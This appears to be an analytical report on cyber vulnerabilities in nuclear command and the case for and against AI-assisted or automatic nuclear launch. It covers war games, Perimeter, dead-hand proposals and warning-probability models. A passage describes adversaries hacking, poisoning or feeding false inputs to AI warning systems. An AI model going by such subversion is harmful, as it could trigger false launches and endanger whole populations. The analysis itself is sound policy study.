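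Three days earlier, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, had advised the owners, operators and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers (NSA, 2026). According to Anthropic and OpenAI, the US standards for these methods rest on different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses. In the text quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

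*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA and two other US bodies issued an urgent advisory but saw no "immediate and widespread threat", and that officials did not say anyone had broken current encryption. New national security purchases were already required to use the newer methods from 1 January 2027. Otto connects the advisory with separate research in which Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of the new standards without breaking them in practice. Anthropic and OpenAI say the undisclosed weaknesses are unrelated to that research.

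Nobody has shown that these weaknesses affect any nuclear system. US law counts systems for the command and control of military forces as national security systems, so the NSA's advice presumably covers nuclear command. But the advice applies to the whole category, without listing which systems use the affected algorithms. An attacker who could break a code would still have to intercept the message, by getting near a radio relay or tapping a cable.

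If a weakness turned out to affect nuclear communications, an attacker might read messages or forge them. Knowing about the weakness could also delay a crew, because if they doubted that an order was genuine, they would want to confirm it some other way. Owners can replace the cryptography long before a crisis, but Otto reports that the NSA also told them to deal with equipment they cannot update, so some replacements will be slow.

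### A war game about hacked nuclear command

The most direct evidence of how people react comes from a war game. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) ran it with 580 players in 115 teams, over twelve sessions at universities, military colleges and elsewhere. About 71% of the players were American. Most players had at least fifteen years of professional experience, but only 16% described themselves as nuclear experts and 15% as cyber experts.

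Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a contested region, declared that it now ruled the region and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, the neighbour invaded and mobilised its nuclear forces, and players learned that it was considering a nuclear first strike. Each team wrote a plan and chose from sixteen kinds of action.

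The researchers randomly gave each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyber weapon that would probably cut off the neighbour's ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. A vulnerability meant that the neighbour had the same kind of weapon to use against the team.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
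|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, only teams with an exploit used them. The teams with just a vulnerability had the most reason to fear losing control of their weapons, but none of them struck first. Many of their players said the vulnerability made them more cautious about nuclear use, and some doubted that their weapons would work. This is strong evidence, at least in this game, against the idea that fear of a cyber-attack alone pushes people to strike first.

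Teams with an exploit were very confident in it. In the second scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of those that also had a vulnerability. Just over 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Many players thought a cyber-attack on nuclear command was less escalatory than an air strike because it was harder to see. In the second scenario, 43 teams wrote plans to destroy or disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Of these, 39 included a cyber-attack on nuclear command, and about half of those 39 combined it with other kinds of attack.

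Vulnerable teams did cope in other dangerous ways. Schneider and colleagues write that many turned to pre-delegation or automation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders", meaning retaliation that would go ahead even if the leaders could not order it. Another told lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on nuclear command. Under the second plan, a cyber-attack alone could have started a nuclear war. The article quotes these plans but gives no figure for how many teams chose them, so it shows that people consider such measures but not how common they are.

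The researchers made the cyber weapons more powerful than real ones are likely to be, so that if the weapons had no effect in the game, they would probably have none in reality either. The teams faced no live opponent who could hit back. Only 9% of teams, about ten at most, used nuclear weapons in the second scenario, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. It is more striking that no team without an exploit used nuclear weapons.

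The game's biggest limit as evidence about decision time is that the players were not short of time. Playing both scenarios took about three hours, and the vulnerability threatened the players' ability to launch, not their ability to tell whether missiles were coming. The game is therefore good evidence about what people do when they fear losing control of their weapons, but it provides little evidence about what they would do with a doubtful warning and three minutes left.

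### How people have reacted so far

The studies that Schneider reviews mostly find no link between cyber operations and more violent crises, and they suggest that these operations can sometimes calm a crisis. One possible explanation is that the physical effects are often small and temporary. Another is that cyber weapons are hard to build and keep working, which makes them awkward for making threats. A third is that people seem to react less emotionally to a hacked computer than to a bombed building.

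But governments may have kept the most serious cases secret, and a leader might react very differently to an attack that seemed to be disabling the country's nuclear weapons.

Schneider adds that people have been especially cautious about nuclear false alarms when they suspected a cyber problem. The officers who distrusted the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were cautious even without that suspicion. In Schneider's games, uncertainty about cyber operations made players anxious, confused and slower.

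Slowing down usually helps in a crisis that lasts a week, but during a ten-minute warning it uses up the time left to decide. A president who is still checking when the deadline passes has at least avoided launching in response to a false alarm, but a real attack could then destroy the silo missiles.

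## Why lost time pushes states to automate or delegate launch

A government that expects its leaders to run out of time during a missile warning can prepare in peacetime by buying faster tools for handling data, authorising officers to launch under stated conditions, building a system that passes launch authority to someone else if the leaders stop responding, or building a machine that launches by itself. Writers often call all of these automation, but in the first three a person still makes the launch decision during the crisis.

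| Response | Who decides to launch | Problem it addresses | New danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data processing | The leader | Checking and consultation use up the minutes | The leader gets a wrong picture sooner |
| Pre-delegation to officers | An officer, under conditions the leader set | There is no time to consult the leader | An officer launches by mistake or without good reason |
| Passing authority on when leaders fall silent | An officer, after a system finds signs of an attack | The leaders are dead or cut off | The system mistakes a broken link for dead leaders |
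| Fully automatic launch | Nobody at the time | No person could respond quickly enough | A false warning starts a war |

### Faster data and earlier authority

Even strong opponents of automated launch want faster data processing. In *Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019), a weapons analyst gives an example from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship, the Aleksandrovsk, loading at a naval base that stored nuclear warheads, and later photographs of it unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the two sets of photographs until January 1963. In the meantime, US military leaders were planning to bomb and invade the island. Software that matched the photographs could have warned them that there might be nuclear warheads there.

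American commanders also hope to save time. According to The War Zone, General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, said in November 2024 that he would like to bring a president options in a couple of minutes instead of a couple of hours. That would help most in a slow crisis, when a president asks for something new. During a missile warning, the options already exist, and Blair's timeline allows one minute for briefing the president on them. Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command wants AI to find the fastest and safest route for an order. In Blair's timeline, writing and sending the launch message takes two minutes, so better routing could save at most that much if the links are working. It could save more if some links are broken.

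Pre-delegation could save more time. In Blair's timeline, 14 minutes pass between the warning crews' report and the end of the president's order, and the president has only seven of them to think. An officer with authority to launch could use nearly all 14, but would have fewer advisers and might know less about the political situation. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) report in *Out of the Loop* that US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. Feaver and Geers examined this delegation as a precedent for cyber defence. The obvious risk is that an officer launches when the leaders would not have wanted to.

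### How the Soviet Perimeter system worked

The closest known approach to automatic launch is Perimeter, a Soviet system from the 1980s that Western writers often call Dead Hand. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, and Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, give accounts that fit together as follows:

1. Someone in authority switched the system on.
2. A network of sensors looked for the radiation, ground tremors and air pressure that a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory would cause.
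3. If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether its communications link to the Soviet leadership still worked.
4. If the link was dead, the system treated the leaders as dead too and passed launch authority to officers in a protected bunker.
5. The officers, of whom Field says there were three, launched small command rockets. These would fly across the country and trigger the launch of the remaining Soviet missiles.

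People were therefore involved in both activation and launch. The Soviet leadership was meant to activate Perimeter only if it feared losing control of its forces, and the missiles would stay in place unless the bunker officers launched the command rockets. Some accounts leave the officers out. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, for example, describes a system that would launch all the remaining missiles once it detected flashes and radioactivity. Schwartz and Horowitz specifically describe a handover to a person and call the system semi-autonomous, which seems the safer reading. It is less clear how much the officers could have judged for themselves. They would have known that the system had detected an explosion and that nobody in Moscow was answering, but perhaps little else.

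The Soviet Union built Perimeter more to ensure retaliation if its leaders were killed than to cope with a shortage of time. The system waited for a nuclear explosion, so the false satellite warning that Petrov dealt with in 1983 could not have triggered it. Leaders who trusted it could also wait before deciding to launch, because they knew the country would retaliate even if they died. A cyber-attack that cut the link to Moscow would have met only one of Perimeter's two conditions. To fake the other, a nuclear explosion, the attacker would have had to falsify readings from several kinds of sensor.

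### The case for an American dead hand

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, proposed going further than the Soviet Union had. In *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019), they argue that the United States faces "attack-time compression". Missiles had already cut the time to respond from hours to minutes. Lowther and McGiffin write that Russia and China are now building weapons that are harder to detect, such as stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic gliders. They quote a RAND engineer who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might strike six minutes after launch. A president might soon have too little time to detect an attack, decide what to do and direct the forces.

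They propose a system in which the president chooses the responses beforehand. AI would detect an attack, pick the response that fits it and send the order. It would act on its own assessment of the incoming weapons, without waiting for an explosion as Perimeter did. This would make it much faster, but would also remove the condition that made Perimeter hard to trigger by accident.

Lowther and McGiffin discuss three alternatives and find drawbacks in all of them. The United States could make its forces better able to survive a first strike, for example by moving missiles by road and rail. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is imminent. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they face the same time pressure and agree to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin also concede that AI fails often and might relieve the time pressure only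 "to a small degree", and they say their main concern is getting the problem recognised.

Lowther and McGiffin mention cyber-attacks only as one of the things that could damage communications. In their argument, missiles cause the shortage of time. Their article is an example of people arguing for automated launch because time is short, but it doesn't show that cyber-attacks cause the shortage.

*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) restated the proposal with more detail about control. Soon after taking office, a president would review many possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. The system would have two modes. In manual mode, it would process warning data faster and remind the president of the response chosen for the most similar attack, but the president would still decide. In automatic mode, it would select and authorise the closest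 response itself. A president in a nuclear crisis could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary, in the hope of deterring an attack.

The 2024 article adds a safeguard against errors. Several algorithms of different designs would do each task, and a person would have to step in if the algorithms disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin compare the algorithms' flaws to the holes in slices of Swiss cheese, which rarely line up. They rule out artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) and would restrict AI to defined tasks, such as judging whether a heat signature comes from a missile.

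Choosing responses in peacetime is the most attractive part of the plan. Lowther and McGiffin write that American presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises, so a president would face a real attack without having practised. A few days of calm thought would probably produce better choices than seven minutes of alarm. But a president could do that preparation and still leave the system in manual mode permanently. The preparation also covers only the attacks on the list. If a real attack resembled none of them, automatic mode would still select the closest match, and the country would carry out a response its president had chosen for a different situation.

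The safeguard has a similar weakness. If the algorithms disagree, the decision goes back to a person, who then has less time to make it. The machine would therefore save the most time when the evidence was clear, which is also when a person would decide fastest. Algorithms that all use the same satellite data may also agree on a wrong answer. Three algorithms could all have misread the sunlight that caused the false alarm of 1983.

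The one real advantage of an automatic system is that it could wait longer before ordering a launch. A president who waits for the ground radars may have only two minutes left to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed, which is barely enough time to hear what the radars found. An automatic system could use those two minutes to compare the satellite and radar data and still send the order on time. Its designers could therefore build it to require better evidence than a hurried president could.

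### What the critics answered

O'Brien denies that the new weapons have changed much, since gliders arrive no sooner than ordinary missiles over long distances. The Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, could hit a port but could not reach Strategic Command's headquarters in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines could threaten Washington, but they already could in the Cold War. O'Brien thinks Russia wants most of these weapons to get past American missile defences.

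The six-minute figure also needs some context. Lowther and McGiffin give the speed of a hypersonic cruise missile as five times the speed of sound, which at high altitude is about 1.5 kilometres a second. In six minutes it would cover:

*1.5 × 360 = 540 kilometres*

So Russia would have to launch it from a ship, submarine or aircraft fairly near the target. Washington is close enough to the coast for that, but most American missile silos are much farther inland. A surprise attack of this kind might kill the president before anyone could react but leave most of the silo missiles intact, at least for a while. The country would then need a living person with authority to give orders, which it could arrange without a machine that launches within minutes.

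Other critics worry more about a false launch. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, told Field that no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another, so developers would have to train an early-warning algorithm entirely on simulated data. Lowther and McGiffin replied in 2024 that the existing warning system collects abundant data for training algorithms on single tasks. They are probably right about recognising a launch, because satellites have recorded many missile tests and space launches. But an automatic system would also have to recognise an attack, and no real examples exist to train it on.

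The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop*, Soviet officials gave it mainly data that fitted their existing fears. The biased results contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. VRYAN could not launch weapons, so people still had time to notice that no attack was coming.

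A war would also damage or distort the data. O'Brien points out that adversaries have every reason to feed false information to sensors before a crisis, and that many of the sensors and communications links would come under attack once fighting began. Lowther and McGiffin had mentioned a computer that plays the board game Go better than any human, but O'Brien answers that a Go player always knows where the pieces are. AI has become much better at handling ambiguous information since 2019, but even an excellent system cannot recover data that no sensor collected.

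This is also why hacking would be more dangerous with an automatic system. A 2018 RAND paper on AI and nuclear war reports that many experts feared an adversary could subvert even a very capable AI by hacking it, poisoning its training data or manipulating its inputs. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a country might use such access to try to start a war between two of its enemies or, before launching a first strike, to stop the victim's system from retaliating.

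When a president makes the decision, false data uses up minutes, but the president can still refuse to act. The same data could cause an automatic system to launch missiles. A state that automates its launch decision because it fears cyber-attacks would therefore give attackers a more valuable target. It would also make the attacker's speed more important, because no person would slow down software that changed false data every few seconds to get past the system's checks.

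The last objection is that the United States does not need to respond so fast. Horowitz told Field that a state with a secure second-strike force "can probably absorb some of these variations in speed", because it can always retaliate later. Lowther and McGiffin answer that a country launching a second strike has already suffered a first. That is true, but automatic launch would prevent the first strike only if the threat of it deterred the attacker. O'Brien would rather spend money on mobile command posts and backup communications.

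### When automation would pay

A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate what this argument depends on. Suppose a state receives a serious warning and can leave the response to either people or a machine.

- *p* is the chance that the warning is real.
- *m* is the chance that people respond too late to a real attack.
- *f* is the chance that the machine launches on a false warning.
- *D* is the cost of a late response.
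- *W* is the cost of a false launch.

To keep things simple, assume that people never launch on a false warning and that the machine is never late. The average cost of relying on people is then *p·m·D*, and the average cost of relying on the machine is *(1 − p)·f·W*. Automation pays only if:

*p·m·D > (1 − p)·f·W*

Suppose one serious warning in a thousand is real, people are too late half the time, and the machine launches on one false warning in a thousand. So *p* = 0.001, *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.001, which gives:

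*0.0005 × D > 0.000999 × W*

A late response would have to cost about twice as much as a false launch. The table shows how this changes with other numbers.

| Change from the example | How large *D* must be |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × *W* |
| People are always too late (*m* = 1) | 1 × *W* |
| Better tools mean people are late one time in ten (*m* = 0.1) | 10 × *W* |
| The machine launches on one false warning in a hundred (*f* = 0.01) | 20 × *W* |
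| A crisis makes the warning ten times as likely to be real (*p* = 0.01) | 0.2 × *W* |
| A crisis raises both *p* and *f* to 0.01 | 2 × *W* |

A late response probably wouldn't do twice as much harm as a false launch. A false launch would probably start a nuclear war that would not otherwise have happened. In a real attack, the incoming warheads would do most of their damage whether or not the victim responded in time, so *D* covers only the extra harm from being late. For the United States, that mainly means losing the silo missiles. Surviving submarines could still retaliate, which reduces *D* further. A state with a few missiles in known places could lose its whole arsenal, so its leaders might see *D* as much larger. Schwartz and Horowitz also think that leaders without a secure second-strike force might be the ones to find automation attractive.

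The risk of a false launch also adds up. If a machine with *f* = 0.001 faced 100 serious false warnings a year, the chance of at least one false launch that year would be:

*1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%*

This is a good reason to keep such a machine switched off in peacetime, as Lowther and McGiffin suggest. In a crisis, a warning is more likely to be real, and the table shows that this strengthens their case considerably. But if O'Brien is right, a crisis is also when the machine would receive the worst data. If a real warning and bad data both become ten times as likely, the result is the same as in peacetime.

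The model leaves out deterrence, the benefit advocates rely on most. If a rival doesn't attack because it knows retaliation is certain, the machine has prevented a nuclear war, which could outweigh a small risk of a false launch. But this counts as a benefit of automation only if the machine adds to the deterrence that submarines already provide, and if the rival knows about the machine and believes it works. In Stanley Kubrick's satire *Dr. Strangelove*, a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter an attack because its builders kept it secret.

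### Fear of falling behind a rival

A government might automate even if it thinks automation is a bad idea, because it expects a rival to do so. Lohn suggests that this fear may do more to bring AI into operational and strategic decisions than improvements in AI itself. He is writing about cyber conflict, and offers this as a possibility without measuring it. The same reasoning easily extends to other kinds of conflict. A state can see its own AI fail in tests but has to guess how good its rival's is, and a cautious planner will tend to assume the worst.

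Some American statements show this pressure. Neuman said that if the military did not consider AI for nuclear command, "then we're going to lose". He was talking about processing data and routing messages, and he insisted on keeping a human in the loop. Lowther and McGiffin make a similar argument about launch itself, writing that Russia and China do not share the moral dilemmas that trouble Americans.

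The argument is much stronger for cyber defence, where a slow defender keeps losing computers, than for nuclear retaliation. If Russia automates its retaliation, its missiles do not reach the United States any sooner, so an American president has as much time to decide as before. The danger is that the Russian system will launch by mistake. An American copy would not reduce that danger, and it could respond to the Russian system's error before anyone could stop it. Automation that helped a rival carry out a faster or better-coordinated first strike would threaten decision time, but a state could respond by making its forces harder to destroy.

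Some early evidence about machines on both sides of a crisis comes from a war game that Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020) describe in the RAND report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. The game covered AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict, and the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. The report also concludes that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding the signals states send each other, especially signals that they want to de-escalate.

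This was a single, exploratory game with no nuclear launch machine, so it cannot show how often such escalation would happen. But it does show that the speed of the systems can cause escalation even when the players did not plan it. The players also used autonomy for a purpose unrelated to saving time, putting their systems on different autonomous settings to show the other side how determined they were.

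### Automation as a way of making threats

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether the same tactic would work with nuclear weapons. Threats to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power are hard to believe, because carrying them out would invite devastating retaliation. They compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer would similarly give up the ability to back down.

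*Delegating Destruction* reports an experiment in which participants read about a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in the United Kingdom and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version the decision remains with Putin, while in the other he announces that AI will launch automatically if Russia's warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on.

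Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The first two used members of the British public, and each person read only one version of the threat. The second used milder wording, without the statement that a computer would make the final decision. The third used members of parliament (MPs). There were so few of them that each read both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, September 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
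|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change (about 39% in both versions) |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | Lower, but the difference could be chance | About 9 percentage points lower |
| Expected chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by accident | Over 13 percentage points higher | Higher | No significant change |

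In the first experiment, 20% of people strongly opposed crossing Putin's line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. Under either threat, though, between 42% and 47% supported crossing it to defend Estonia.

The results for MPs are the most interesting, because MPs are closer to real decisions, but also the hardest to interpret. Automation made the MPs less willing to cross the line, but it did not make them think Russia was more likely to carry out its threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so preferred to avoid the worst outcome, or that they may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Nine percentage points of 117 MPs is about ten people, so it would be good to replicate the result in a larger group before relying on it.

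The experiment also favoured automation in one respect, because participants had official confirmation that the machine was on, whereas a real government would have to judge whether Putin was bluffing. *Out of the Loop* reports that MPs put the chance of Russian nuclear use at 34.3% after a vague warning, 38.5% after an explicit nuclear threat and 39.1% after an automated one. The explicit threat produced most of that rise even without a machine.

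The motive in this experiment is coercion. Putin is not short of time in the scenario, since he chooses when to invade and when to make the threat. He would gain from automation because it takes away his ability to back down. So if a state did build such a system, that alone would not show that faster attacks had forced it to. Better early warning or more survivable submarines might persuade a state that feared losing its weapons to give up automatic launch, but they would not remove the temptation to use it for blackmail.

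The experiment also measured how the targets of a threat react, not whether leaders would give up control of their own weapons. Leaders might well refuse. Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the risk of escalation and the loss of personal control may make them reluctant. The best evidence so far that people would consider giving up control comes from the 2023 war game, in which some teams with vulnerable nuclear command planned retaliation that their leaders could not stop.

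### What nuclear states have done so far

Russia is the only state publicly known to have a system that passes on launch authority automatically, called Perimeter. The commander of its Strategic Missile Forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on "combat duty", according to Reader Supported News. Lowther and McGiffin cite a later interview in which Viktor Yesin, a former senior commander of those forces, said the system had been improved and was functioning. Both commanders had a reason to say so, since Perimeter cannot deter rivals who think it has stopped working. Schwartz and Horowitz say only that it may still be active in some form.

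Parts of the US warning system have been automated for decades, and the United States is now adding AI to tasks around the launch decision. Cotton said in October 2024 that Strategic Command was developing AI tools to help leaders respond to complex and urgent situations, but that AI must never make the decisions. Air Force and Space Force officers want AI to predict when equipment will need maintenance and to spot threats to their networks. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, also says AI could make nuclear forces more efficient at maintenance and planning, neither of which involves a decision to launch.

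Scharre and Depp (2026) write in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses of AI are currently "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, military operations and office work. They mention cybersecurity for NC3 as one area where work on AI has continued. Machine-speed cyber-attacks justify this use more directly than any other use of AI in nuclear forces. It may also protect a leader's time to decide, since an intruder who never reaches the warning data cannot make anyone recheck it.

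The United States, China, Britain and France have each made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons. Russia has not, which is one reason Schwartz and Horowitz chose it for their scenario. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), they call automated Russian launch a "highly concerning possibility" but do not claim that Russia has built such a system. There is no public evidence that any state has removed the last person from the launch decision.

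Outsiders would struggle to find out if a state had automated launch. If Perimeter still works as Schwartz and Horowitz describe, Russia already has the sensors, the check on communications and the command rockets. It could make the system fully automatic by replacing the officers in the bunker with software, and a satellite photograph of the bunker would look the same afterwards.

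## What a person can judge in a few minutes with machine help

As far as outsiders know, every nuclear-armed state still leaves the launch decision to a person. That person cannot see the missiles and has a few minutes to decide whether to believe the picture that software has produced from satellite and radar data.

The person deciding has to judge whether the warning is real, who is responsible, and what would be lost by waiting. Software can help a good deal with the first question by comparing a suspected launch with records of many earlier ones. Responsibility is often harder to establish. A missile rising from a known silo field has an obvious owner, but a missile from a submarine may not, and finding out who tampered with warning data could take months. What a government would lose by waiting depends mostly on which weapons would survive an attack, and it can work that out years in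 advance.

Agahi distinguishes detecting a launch from judging a threat. AI may be good at detection, but judging a threat also requires political and military context that AI may lack. For example, an announced missile test and a surprise attack might produce the same heat signature.

### The odds that a warning is real

Suppose a warning system checks for attacks each day, and a real attack occurs on 1 day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 0.1% of quiet days, or roughly once every three years. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

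A million periods would then look like this:

| | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|
| Periods | 100 | 999,900 |
| Warnings | 99 | about 1,000 |

*chance that a warning is real = 99 ÷ (99 + 1,000) ≈ 9%*

Although the system is very accurate, about ten of every eleven warnings are false because quiet periods are far more common than attacks. If interference raises the false-alarm rate to 1%, the system produces about 10,000 false alarms alongside the same 99 real warnings, and the chance that a warning is real falls to about 1%. An attacker could therefore make warnings nearly worthless without hiding any missiles, because leaders would have good reason to doubt almost all of them and might also doubt a real one.

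The result also depends heavily on how likely an attack was before the warning. If a crisis raises that chance to 1 in 100, the same warning is real about 91% of the time, or 50% of the time with the interference. No sensor can measure how likely a rival is to attack, so two advisers could agree about everything on the screen and still disagree about whether to believe the warning.

Software that gives a single probability can hide this disagreement. The Irregular Warfare Center commentary describes a hypothetical official whose AI system reports a 94% probability of a launch, but who cannot reconstruct how it reached that figure. It argues that Petrov found his console easier to overrule because he knew how his satellites could fail. The official would also need to know what the 94% measures. If it is the share of attacks that the system detects, then with the false-alarm rate of 0.1% above,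 the warning has less than a 9% chance of being real. If it is the chance that this particular warning is real, someone had to give the system an estimate of how likely an attack was, and the official might disagree with that estimate.

### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can greatly improve these odds. In the table, each sensor is assumed to detect 99% of attacks and give false alarms in 0.1% of quiet periods.

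| What happens | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| One sensor gives a warning and there is no other | 9% |
| Two independent sensors both give a warning | 99% |
| One gives a warning and the other, though working, does not | 0.1% |
| Both give a warning, but 1% of each one's false alarms come from a shared fault | 90% |
| Both give a warning, but half of each one's false alarms come from a shared fault | 16% |
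| Both give a warning, but all their false alarms come from a shared fault | 9% |

If two independent sensors each have a 0.001 chance of a false alarm in a quiet period, the chance that both give one in the same period is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Requiring both sensors to agree slightly increases the number of missed attacks, from one in a hundred to about two. It also takes time, because the radars can confirm a satellite warning only minutes later.

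A fault shared by two warning systems quickly removes the benefit of having both, as it does with backup communication routes. Two matching warnings still look much more convincing than one, however. The fault could be in a common power supply or clock, or in the software that combines the data. If one program merges the satellite and radar feeds before anyone sees them, an attacker who corrupts it can make the two appear to agree. This is a good reason to let warning crews see the separate feeds as well as the combined picture.

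### How AI could give leaders more time

Early-warning systems can report an attack that isn't happening or miss one that is. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) suggests that AI could reduce both kinds of error, because it can process far more data under time pressure than people can. A leader who has just received a warning would benefit much more from fewer false alarms than from fewer missed attacks. If software cut the false-alarm rate in the example to a tenth, the chance that a warning was real would rise from 9% to 50%. If it cut missed attacks to a tenth instead, the chance would stay at about 9%.

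Developers are trying to reduce false alarms. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Hays adds that AI may help separate real threats from space debris and reflected sunlight, which probably caused Petrov's false alarm. Software can also look for odd readings that suggest broken equipment. This might have caught the faulty chip of 1980, but it might work less well against an attacker who had studied normal readings.

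Mishra and Reiner report that the North American Aerospace Defense Command's tool for merging sensor data has helped operators assess threats faster than when the data was in separate systems.

In the earlier ten-minute example, rechecking a sensor feed and restoring a link left the president three minutes. Suppose software checks the feed in one minute and finds another route for messages in half a minute:

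*10 − 1 − 0.5 = 8.5 minutes*

Software that detected the intruder a week earlier would help even more, because staff could repair the feed before any warning came. AI might also prepare options sooner. Hays describes tools that would simulate an adversary's reactions to a possible American move almost in real time. A president could ask what would happen after a limited response and get an answer during the call, though that answer would be much harder to check than a sensor reading.

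### Where the saved minutes go

In conventional war, armed forces have used such savings at least partly to attack more targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, American software that helps to identify targets. With it, a US Army unit of twenty people performed about as well as a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than two thousand support staff. In the 2026 war against Iran, the software reportedly gave commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. Commanders could have used some of the saved hours to examine each target for longer.

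In a nuclear warning, by contrast, if staff save any minutes, the president can use them to think. In Blair's timeline, a president who decides at minute 11 gains nothing over one who decides at minute 17. Speed matters more in missile defence, because an interceptor has to launch in time to meet the missile. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reports that senior US officers see a key role for AI in the command system of Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield.

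But a government could still waste the extra minutes. Its planners might decide that the software is good enough to skip the radar check, or rely more on launching under attack because it now looks easier. Hays warns that automation could bypass the sensors needed to corroborate a first warning, and leave people too little time to deliberate. Mishra and Reiner quote US Strategic Command's plan to use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making". That could mean speeding up the work that comes before a decision, which would give the president more time, or speeding up the decision itself, which would give the president less.

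### Control in name only

A person can have the formal power to make a decision and still have little control over it. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting when people lose control of AI, explains that this happens when people have to work too fast, cannot see the underlying data, or belong to an organisation that values speed more than checking.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, think fast AI systems will make this almost unavoidable in a major war. In *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, they predict that overloaded officers will improvise, perhaps by approving recommendations in bundles, accepting them without proper scrutiny, or changing the software's settings without permission. Hill and Gerras quote a user of Lavender, an Israeli AI system for selecting bombing targets in Gaza, who spent 20 seconds on each target and reported having "zero added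 value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that how people used the system reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If so, the commanders' rules mattered more than time pressure on the operators.

The conveyor-belt argument also depends on a huge number of decisions. Another Lavender user spoke of 36,000 targets waiting, but a president would have one decision to make. Warning crews have more, though even in 1979 and 1980 the American centres held only about five routine conferences a day. The argument would apply much better to crews in a large conventional war, who might have to sort through hundreds of missile tracks an hour.

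Lack of access to the underlying data is a more serious problem for a president, who has time for only a short briefing. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of nuclear launch decisions. The Irregular Warfare Center commentary points out that they did not address AI in the systems that inform those decisions. A leader could comply with the agreement and still approve a recommendation that nobody in the room could check. Hays puts AI advice that people treat as authoritative under time pressure in his top category of risk, along with AI that launches weapons without human approval.

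Similar worries have arisen about conventional targeting. On 28 February 2026, during the war against Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi uses the case to illustrate the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that critics at a Washington hearing in September made the same point about speed. A president who wants to save the silo missiles faces a fixed deadline, whereas commanders can usually postpone a conventional strike to check their evidence.

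### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine. People can die as a result of either error. In 2003, errors by the automated tracking and identification system of the American Patriot air defence missile contributed to two accidents that killed three people in total.

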